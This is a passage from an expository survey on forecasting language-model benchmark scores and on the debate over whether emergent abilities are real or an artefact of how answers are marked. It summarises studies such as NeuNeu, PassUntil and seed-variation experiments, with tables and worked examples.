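The methods described so far need a series of smaller models. Developers in the middle of a run also have its early checkpoints, which are quite informative. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how accuracy curves continue. It learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies over the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to individual tokens in a sample of text.

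Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 1.99 points on average. An S-shaped formula that converts loss into accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish ahead 76.6 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent for the formula. It gives a range as well as a single figure, and its 80 per cent ranges contained the actual result 77.6 per cent of the time, so a developer can tell fairly well when a forecast is uncertain.

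On these tasks, about 90 per cent of the improvement over the S-shaped formula came from replacing it with a network that could learn from past benchmark accuracies. The rest came from also giving the network individual token probabilities. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with their average, a measure like the usual loss figure, the network did no better than with past accuracies alone.

Early scores are much less useful on hard tasks, where every checkpoint may score close to zero. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid this problem by having the model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own. At each token, they record how well the model predicted what the expert wrote next. A model that cannot solve a problem might still, given the first half of the solution, rank the expert's next token among its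 five most likely. The researchers use ten such measures, including the model's uncertainty and the rank of the expert's token. They average each in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare words, which makes 80 candidate metrics.

For their best-known result, they took 18 finished models from six families and trained a program to combine the 80 metrics to reproduce the models' ranking on four of six hard reasoning benchmarks. On the two benchmarks not used in training, the program's rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Part of that advantage comes from training the program to combine 80 metrics, whereas loss is a single number. The best single metric, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54.

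They also tested forecasts within a single run, the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and compared the predictions with the actual accuracy at step 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the error was 0.3 percentage points with the expert-solution metric and 9 percentage points with loss.

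HellaSwag was an unusually good case. Over all ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with the new metric, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with training compute. The new metric was the most accurate on five of the ten, loss on three and compute on two. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the prediction from the new metric was off by 6.9 points, while the one from compute was almost exactly right.

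Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, points out that the approach still needs some benchmark scores from early in the run to fit the curve that connects the metric to accuracy. A complete forecast would also have to predict the metric's final value. Patel and colleagues tested that separately and did well, with an average error of about 3 per cent of the metric's range, but over a fourfold increase in training rather than eighteenfold. They haven't yet shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where it would be most valuable.

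### How far the forecasts reach

The main tests compare as follows:

| Forecast | Fitted on | Tested on | Increase in compute | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Models of up to 1.4B parameters | Average of 17 tasks, 6.9B model | About 20 times | Under 1 point |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 12 benchmarks, larger runs | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
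| Xu and colleagues | Eight models of up to 12B parameters | 8 benchmarks, 70B model | About 27 times | 1.6 points, or 2.7 without Qwen2-72B |
| Hu and colleagues | Other runs, plus the first fifth of the target run | 66 tasks, rest of the run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of a 7B run | 10 benchmarks, step 1.4 million | About 18 times | 2.4 points |

Whether an error of two points is small depends on how much the scores vary. Hu and colleagues include a baseline that always predicts a task's average score in the runs used for training. On SocialIQA this baseline was off by only 2.4 points, so a method could look accurate there just by predicting the average. NeuNeu's error was 0.8 points. On BoolQ the baseline was off by 7.0 points and NeuNeu by 5.3, a poor forecast that the average error across tasks hides.

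These studies also favour tasks that weak models can already do to some extent. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks for that reason, Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs near chance, and Xu and colleagues set aside questions that no small model had solved. This selection probably explains much of why their results differ from those of Lourie, Hu and Cho, who kept all 46 tasks. Forecasts of benchmark accuracy look fairly dependable once models have begun to improve on a task, at least for another five- to thirtyfold increase in compute. None of these studies tested forecasts over anything near the 3,800-fold increase in Meta's Llama 3 forecast, or forecasts of when a model will first gain an ability.

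### When equal loss means equal ability

Many of these methods use loss as a proxy for ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for this, finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capability as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues tested this in *Small-Scale Experiments* by comparing two transformer designs, one much harder to train well than the other. On several simple benchmarks, including the easy version of ARC, models of both designs fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy.

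The rule stops working when models are trained on different data. Gadre's models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on held-out C4 text because they had seen more text of that kind, but they did no better on benchmarks than models trained on the other two datasets. The 18 models in Patel's ranking came from different developers with different data, so it isn't surprising that loss ranked them badly.

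Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader public dataset. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text. When the researchers measured loss on code instead, the C4 models did better. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so a C4 model predicts code worse than an equally capable RedPajama model. If the two have the same loss on code, the C4 model tends to be stronger overall.

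There is also evidence against the rule when the data do stay the same. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on other tasks. They attribute this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. Xu and colleagues found that, among models trained on one data mixture, smaller models could outscore larger ones on the CEval benchmark at the same training loss. They also found that models whose learning rate fell along a cosine curve always did worse on GSM8K than models with a constant learning rate and the same loss.

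Xu and colleagues suggest that a smaller model generalises better at a given loss because it needs more training steps to reach it. The learning-rate result may have a related cause, since lowering the learning rate reduces the loss quickly, and a model on the cosine schedule may therefore reach a given loss after seeing less text. If so, equal loss is a more reliable sign of equal accuracy between finished models with similar training schedules than between checkpoints at different stages of their runs. Even then it is approximate, because models that appear to follow the same curve on a chart can differ by several points.

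If a developer plans to change the data partway through a run, the small models have to go through the same change. Xu and colleagues planned a final stage of training on higher-quality text, so they trained each small model on a proportionate amount of that text before making a new forecast. Their forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model were off by an average of 2.18 points. They were 3.7 points too high on MATH and 4.8 too low on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

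## Arithmetic scores that stop jumping when marked differently

Forecasts of benchmark scores are least reliable where small models score close to zero and larger ones suddenly do well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Arithmetic became the main example for both sides.

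### Abilities that appear with size

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities by scale, meaning model size or training compute: scores stay near chance level up to some threshold and then rise well above it. Their list includes these abilities, with the smallest model that showed each one:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
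| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The arithmetic scores rise steeply with model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. The largest model still did poorly on longer numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model got 25 to 26 per cent of four-digit problems right and 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit ones.

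Two members of Wei's team also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, by the shape of their curves. They labelled 67 as emergent, 42 of which emerged only with Google's PaLM models. Arithmetic scores jumped less often than they expected, and scores on several simple arithmetic tasks rose smoothly. The thresholds depended on more than model size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different way of encoding digits may explain this.

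### How a steady gain turns into a jump

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long. (L stands for length here, not loss.) If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

exact match ≈ p^L

The table shows what happens as p rises:

| Probability of each token being right | Average wrong tokens in 30 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
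|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% |

When p goes from 0.80 to 0.90, the model makes half as many mistakes, but its score on 30-token answers barely moves. The score rises by 34 points when p goes from 0.95 to 0.98. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

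Longer answers also reach any given score later. Exact match passes 50 per cent when p reaches 0.87 for a five-token answer and 0.977 for a 30-token one. This fits the list above, where three-digit arithmetic appears in a smaller GPT-3 model than four- and five-digit arithmetic. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence in Language Models* (2026) formalises the argument for answers with several fields and proves that exact match can never exceed the average share of correct fields.

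To connect p to model size, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that the loss per token follows a power law. With N for the number of parameters and c and a for positive constants:

loss per token = (c/N)^a

p = e^(−(c/N)^a)

exact match ≈ e^(−L(c/N)^a)

If each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss per token, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, exact match on a 30-token answer rises from 0.2 to 5 to 22 per cent. Nothing in the formula changes abruptly. The negative logarithm of exact match is L(c/N)^a, where L is the answer's length in tokens, N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants. This is a power law, much like the one OpenAI fitted to GPT-4's pass rates on coding problems.

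The three addition scores allow a rough check. The negative logarithms of 1, 8 and 80 per cent are 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. A power law through the first two predicts 0.34 for the model with 175 billion parameters, or an accuracy of about 72 per cent, compared with the actual 80. The prediction is sensitive to rounding, since a score of 0.5 or 1.5 per cent for the smallest model would have given predicted accuracies of 81 or 63 per cent. Still, the leap from 8 to 80 per cent is close to what steady progress on each token would produce. The calculation was made in hindsight from only three models, and would have been impossible if the smaller ones had scored zero.

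### When the tokens are not independent

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. They defend it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

When a model samples an answer one token at a time, the probability that the whole answer is right is exactly the product of the probabilities that each token is right, given that the earlier ones are. The formula simplifies this by using the same probability, p, for every token of every question. Suppose answers are 30 tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions but has a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right on the other half. Its average is 95 per cent, for which the formula gives an exact match of 21 per cent. The actual figure is 52 per cent, because the model always answers the easier half correctly.

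In an extreme case, two models could both get 95 per cent of tokens right but have very different exact-match scores. One could get 95 per cent of answers completely right and every token wrong in the rest, scoring 95 per cent. The other could make one or two mistakes in every 30-token answer and score zero. So if larger models make their mistakes on fewer questions, exact match can jump while token accuracy barely changes, and a smooth trend in token accuracy wouldn't explain the jump.

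GPT-3's results also depart from a constant p. It scored 80 per cent on three-digit addition, which means it got each digit right about 93 per cent of the time, if we simplify by counting one token per digit. At that rate, it should get 74 per cent of four-digit answers and 69 per cent of five-digit ones right, but it got about 25 and 10 per cent. Longer sums seem to make each digit harder, perhaps because there are more carries. The formula explains why exact-match scores change steeply, but it can't be used to predict the score on one length from the score on another without knowing how p changes.

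### When a zero is not a zero

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also argue that small tests make jumps look sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.80 would get 0.12 per cent of 30-token answers exactly right on average, so it would score zero on that test about 88 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 2,400 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, or about 300,000 attempts if the model succeeds once in 100,000.

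Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method called PassUntil for measuring such low rates. It works as follows:

1. The model samples an answer to a question, and a program checks it.
2. The program repeats this until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.
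4. If the model hasn't succeeded often enough after a set limit, such as 100,000 attempts, the program stops.

The method makes few attempts at easy questions and many at hard ones. With such a small r, the estimates are rough and tend to be too high. When r = 2 and the success rate is low, r/K averages about twice the true value.

Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Many models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded occasionally, and larger models succeeded more often. On one HumanEval problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, but the success rate was 0.06 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.8 per cent at 1.5 billion. On an easier problem, the rate rose from 0.4 per cent for the smallest model to 80 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters.

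The researchers then fitted curves to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the largest one. For hard problems with too few successes, they also used the loss on a correct answer. The results were:

| Task | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series trained on code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, series trained on code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
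| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The abstract highlights the first result, which was off by 0.05 per cent of the actual value. The emoji forecast was 19 per cent too high, which is still impressive for a task that Wei and colleagues list as emergent. An ordinary test of that task would probably have shown only zeros. The extrapolation was short, since the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the next one.

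PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the rare real successes. It also didn't make every task predictable. Hu, Liu and colleagues tried eight tasks that ask a model to continue an unusual pattern, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the scaling law predicted. On each of the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

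The need to get several steps right can't explain this acceleration. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if each step follows a scaling law at its own rate, the chance of getting all of them right improves more slowly than a single law would predict, because the step that improves slowest increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a large model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over. A curve based on this idea fitted the results better, but they describe their evidence for the idea as superficial.

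### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested arithmetic in the four versions of GPT-3 then available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two solved examples in each prompt. With exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. They then marked the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with size.

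They also generated more test questions. All four models did better than chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues raise several objections to this test. Counting edits makes 2724 and 9725 equally good answers to 4237 + 5487, because each is one edit away from the right answer, 9724, although 2724 is 7,000 too low and 9725 is off by only 1. They also point out that the chart for the larger test set has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10 to 100 per cent looks no bigger than one from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The match between the formula and the data is only visual, with no measure of fit. It is also hard to judge the smoothness of a curve from four models when the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

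Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also tested the broader BIG-Bench benchmark, expecting jumps to appear under certain metrics rather than on certain tasks. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model to the next. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. The emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92 per cent were under two of them, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice marking.

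How much the 92 per cent proves depends on what share of the benchmark's results use those two metrics. If nearly all of them did, the two metrics would also account for nearly all of the jumps. The finding also depends on the cut-off for the emergence score, which the researchers set at above 100, according to Berti and colleagues. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the step from 20 to 90 a jump.

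Re-marking the same answers is better evidence that jumps come from the metric than counting how many metrics show them. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score to re-mark multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks and say that one of them didn't show a jump to begin with.

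In the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in the scores of image models. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger. When the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. They got similar results by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. If accuracy on one image rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of getting ten out of ten rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent.

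The image experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The researchers' wording became more cautious between versions. The April 2023 preprint calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the conference version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds that some abilities may really appear abruptly.

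### Why the whole answer still matters

Replying to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps turn into smooth curves under another metric, but he doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use. The same goes for an account number with one wrong digit. A model whose accuracy on such answers rises from 0.1 to 74 per cent has become useful, even if the probability of each token improved smoothly.

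Changing the metric also leaves the original forecasting problem unsolved. Wei says a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let researchers predict exact match, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. His team had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but they couldn't tell from this where the scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine (2024) quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, that the critics don't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. Hu, Liu and colleagues also reject a change of metric as an explanation, because it doesn't account for the sudden rise in exact match.

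Critics have told Wei that the curves would look smooth with enough models of intermediate size. He replies that the score would still be flat below some threshold, and extending a flat line wouldn't predict the rise. He also mentions tasks such as Hindsight Neglect, on which performance falls with model size before it rises. The p^L argument doesn't explain that fall, since exact match always rises when p does.

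Later work has partly answered Wei's demand for a forecast. Meta forecast Llama 3's performance by first predicting the loss on the correct answers, and PassUntil predicted exact success rates directly. But such forecasts are fragile when answers are long. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.97 and it turns out to be 0.98, the forecast for exact match on a 30-token answer is 40 per cent and the result is 55. On a 300-token answer, the forecast is 0.01 per cent and the result is 0.2 per cent, about 20 times as high. A smooth curve for p is therefore useful for predicting whole answers only if the forecast of p is extremely precise.

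The defenders are right that the change in exact match is real and often matters most to users, but it is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, as the critics argue. Determining whether a particular jump reflects such a change requires other evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) both report abrupt changes that remain under continuous metrics.

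### Reading a jump between checkpoints

Both sides mostly compared finished models of different sizes, but the mathematics is the same when p rises during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies the criticism to training. It accepts that an S-shaped score curve doesn't establish a phase transition (a rapid change in how a model computes or behaves) and looks for continuous measurements inside the model instead.

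Suppose a developer sees exact-match scores of 0, 0, 4 and 21 per cent at four successive checkpoints. If the answers are about 30 tokens long, the last two scores fit values of p around 0.90 and 0.95, and p could already have been 0.80 when the score was zero. The developer can check this by re-marking the saved outputs with partial credit, recording the probability of each correct token, and running more questions at the early checkpoints. If p rose steadily, the jump is no reason to think anything unusual happened between the second and third checkpoints. Nor were the early zeros evidence that the ability was absent, which matters if the test is for something dangerous.

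A steady average doesn't rule out a sudden change, though. A 30-token answer might have 29 routine tokens, each of which the model gets right 99 per cent of the time, and one that depends on a calculation it can't yet do. If the model gets that token right 10 per cent of the time at one checkpoint and 95 per cent at the next, average token accuracy rises only from 96 to 99 per cent, but exact match rises from 7 to 71 per cent. A chart of the average would show what looks like ordinary progress, even though the model has learned the calculation the answer depends on. To see that change, the developer has to plot the probability of that token separately.

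## Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Some jumps in benchmark scores remain even when researchers give partial credit, so the way they mark answers doesn't produce every jump. These appear in experiments that plot scores against pretraining loss, and in others that train the same model many times with different seeds.

### A shared threshold in the loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against the checkpoint's training loss. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, regardless of model size.

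On eight of the benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

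Past the threshold the scores climb gradually, so the curve bends rather than leaping from failure to success. Nobody knows why the curves for four such different tests bend at the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions probably isn't the whole explanation, because scores on the reading test RACE, which has a similar format to MMLU, improved from the start, and GSM8K isn't multiple choice.

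### How a smooth metric can stay flat

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to check whether the scoring method had caused the bend. One is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. The other is the Brier score, where lower is better. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the options' probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores (0.25 − 1)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

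Here are three invented models on a test whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D:

| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of the right option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Gives every option 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gives the right option 0.7 and the others 0.1 on half the questions, and 0.25 to every option on the rest | 62.5% | 0.475 | 0.435 |

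The first two models' answers don't depend on the question, yet the second has half the Brier score of the first. A model that gives the same four probabilities to every question scores 0.5 plus the sum of their squares, which is lowest, at 0.75, when the four are equal. A model can therefore improve its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability equally over the four letters instead of putting it all on one.

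In the real checkpoints, the average probability of the right option stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that, but was no better than 0.75 until the same point. Both metrics are smooth, yet neither showed any sign of learning until accuracy did. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found similar bends in OpenLLaMA, a different model family, when they measured log probabilities on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

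The 0.75 baseline also weakens one of the main arguments that metrics create jumps. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored several tasks with the Brier score, the jumps in the LaMDA models' results disappeared. Du and colleagues point out that the published scores make sense only if they were divided by the number of options. In that case, an even guess would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. Much of the smooth improvement would then have come from smaller models getting closer to an even guess.

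### Turning a loss threshold into a forecast

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size, even if the loss itself falls smoothly. For a fixed amount of training data, Du and colleagues write the loss as

L(N) = E + (c/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that would remain in an unlimited model, and c and α are constants. Suppose that E is 1.7, α is 0.3 and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. Then a model with 2 billion has a loss of 2.27 and one with 4 billion has 2.16. If an ability appears at 2.2, the first two models score at chance and the third does better. The crossing comes at about 3.1 billion parameters.

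A forecaster who knew the threshold could therefore predict how large a model needs to be. But finding the threshold from the curve requires training a model that crosses it. A small error in the threshold also changes the predicted size a lot. In this example, a threshold of 2.1 instead of 2.2 would double the required size to 6.5 billion parameters.

The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Even a shared way of measuring loss may not help if the data differ. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training Llama 2 7B on either Basque text alone or Basque with 20 per cent English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same perplexity on held-out Basque, but the mixed version's benchmark accuracy jumped by eight points between steps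 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version's never did. Du and colleagues claimed only that equal loss means equal performance when the training data stay the same, so the experiment limits their result but does not contradict it, although Berti and colleagues treat it as a direct contradiction. The limit matters to developers because they often change the data partway through a run.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

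Performance can change even when the average score stays flat. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models from many developers on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They sorted the questions into ten groups by how well the models below the threshold did on them. For each question, they calculated the right option's share of the total probability the model gave to the listed options, then used the squared distance between that share and 1 as the score.

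As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, and the overall score began to climb at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again. Suppose the right option's average share falls from 0.45 to 0.40 on easy questions and rises from 0.10 to 0.15 on hard ones. The average over both stays at 0.275. If the next model reaches 0.55 and 0.30, the average jumps to 0.425, even though performance on the hard questions was already improving.

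On some individual questions, larger models do not consistently do better. Asked what people make from cacao seeds, the Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a share of 0.37, the one with 160 million gave it 0.71, and the one with 1 billion gave it 0.32. On a hard question about what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, the same three models gave the right answer, "none of these", shares of 0.11, 0.02 and 0.18.

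Wu and Lo suggest that distractions mislead small models on the hard questions. In one of their examples, the question is where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. But they also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, so the example is weak evidence that they overlooked the negation.

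Sorting the questions by difficulty may also create part of the pattern. Suppose medium-sized models become more confident without knowing more. Their confident guesses will be right on some questions and wrong on others. Because Wu and Lo used these same models to measure difficulty, the questions guessed correctly will end up in the easy groups and those guessed incorrectly in the hard groups. The groups' scores would then move apart and come back together once larger models learned the answers. Choosing the groups with one set of models and plotting the trends with another would help rule this out.

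Wu and Lo also used the two trends to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the curves and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted a steep rise on MMLU, which an S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy missed. However, they identified the threshold by eye after seeing the larger models' results, and chose the curves' shapes to match patterns they had already observed. More flexible curves gave poor forecasts. Wu and Lo didn't find the opposing trends on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores improve steadily. The hard questions' recovery also mostly disappeared when they measured accuracy instead.

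### The same recipe with different luck

All of these curves use one run, or very few, at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds. For addition, they trained 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and markers to line up the digits, and then tested them on numbers of 40 digits. For counting, they trained 250 models of each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and then tested them on sequences of 60.

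At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that handled the longer problems well and one that mostly failed. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, so a chart following one seed across sizes could show either a steady rise or a sudden jump. In the addition task, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain size. The share of models scoring above 20 per cent grew much more gradually, as did the average score of those models, except for a sudden improvement between two layers and three.

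The researchers checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, and averaged these losses over all answers. They chose the worst token because an average over 40 digits would hide a single wrong one. The two clusters still appeared under this measure, which has no pass mark and so can't by itself turn a gradual change into a jump.

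Similar clusters appeared in a grammar task, where models turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the two rules give different questions, 80 models with three layers formed a single cluster around 70 per cent. Among 80 models with six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models had learned a consistent rule, and which rule they learned depended on the seed.

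Chance can also explain some cases where larger models do worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider. Average accuracy among the successful models improved throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

### Eighty versions of a small Qwen model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

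When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 versions scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, they split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or higher. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored about chance or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that level consistently at 10 per cent.

The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. A statistical test put the chance of seeing such a pattern at less than 1 in 1,000 if there were only one cluster. But the training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer watching only that measure would have had no obvious sign that the models were dividing into two groups.

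However, the clusters differ mainly in whether the model has relearned a fairly basic ability, replying with one of the listed options. Guessing would earn 25 per cent, so a model scoring near zero isn't giving valid answers. The experiment also repaired damaged models instead of training new ones.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided the second problem by studying ordinary pretraining runs of Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one test, the model sees a sequence containing a 9, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the 9. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. The successful models learned the task at widely different times,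 and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability of the right token, a measure with no pass/fail threshold. In the runs they show, it stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. They trace the change to what the models' attention layers had learned. They tested each ability with a single prompt, which keeps the jump sharp. They note that the ability can emerge at slightly different times for different examples of the same task, so scores on a benchmark with many questions would rise over a longer period.

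### How an average can hide the jumps

Ten runs that differ only in their seeds might each score 5 per cent on a task until they learn it and 90 per cent from then on. If one more run learns the task at each checkpoint, the average rises from 5 to 90 per cent in equal steps of 8.5 points. The average looks like steady progress, even though each run jumps straight from 5 to 90.

The same can happen across model sizes. Suppose a developer could train ten finished models at each of five sizes, with these results:

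| Size | Successful runs out of ten | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 30.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 64.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 81.5% |

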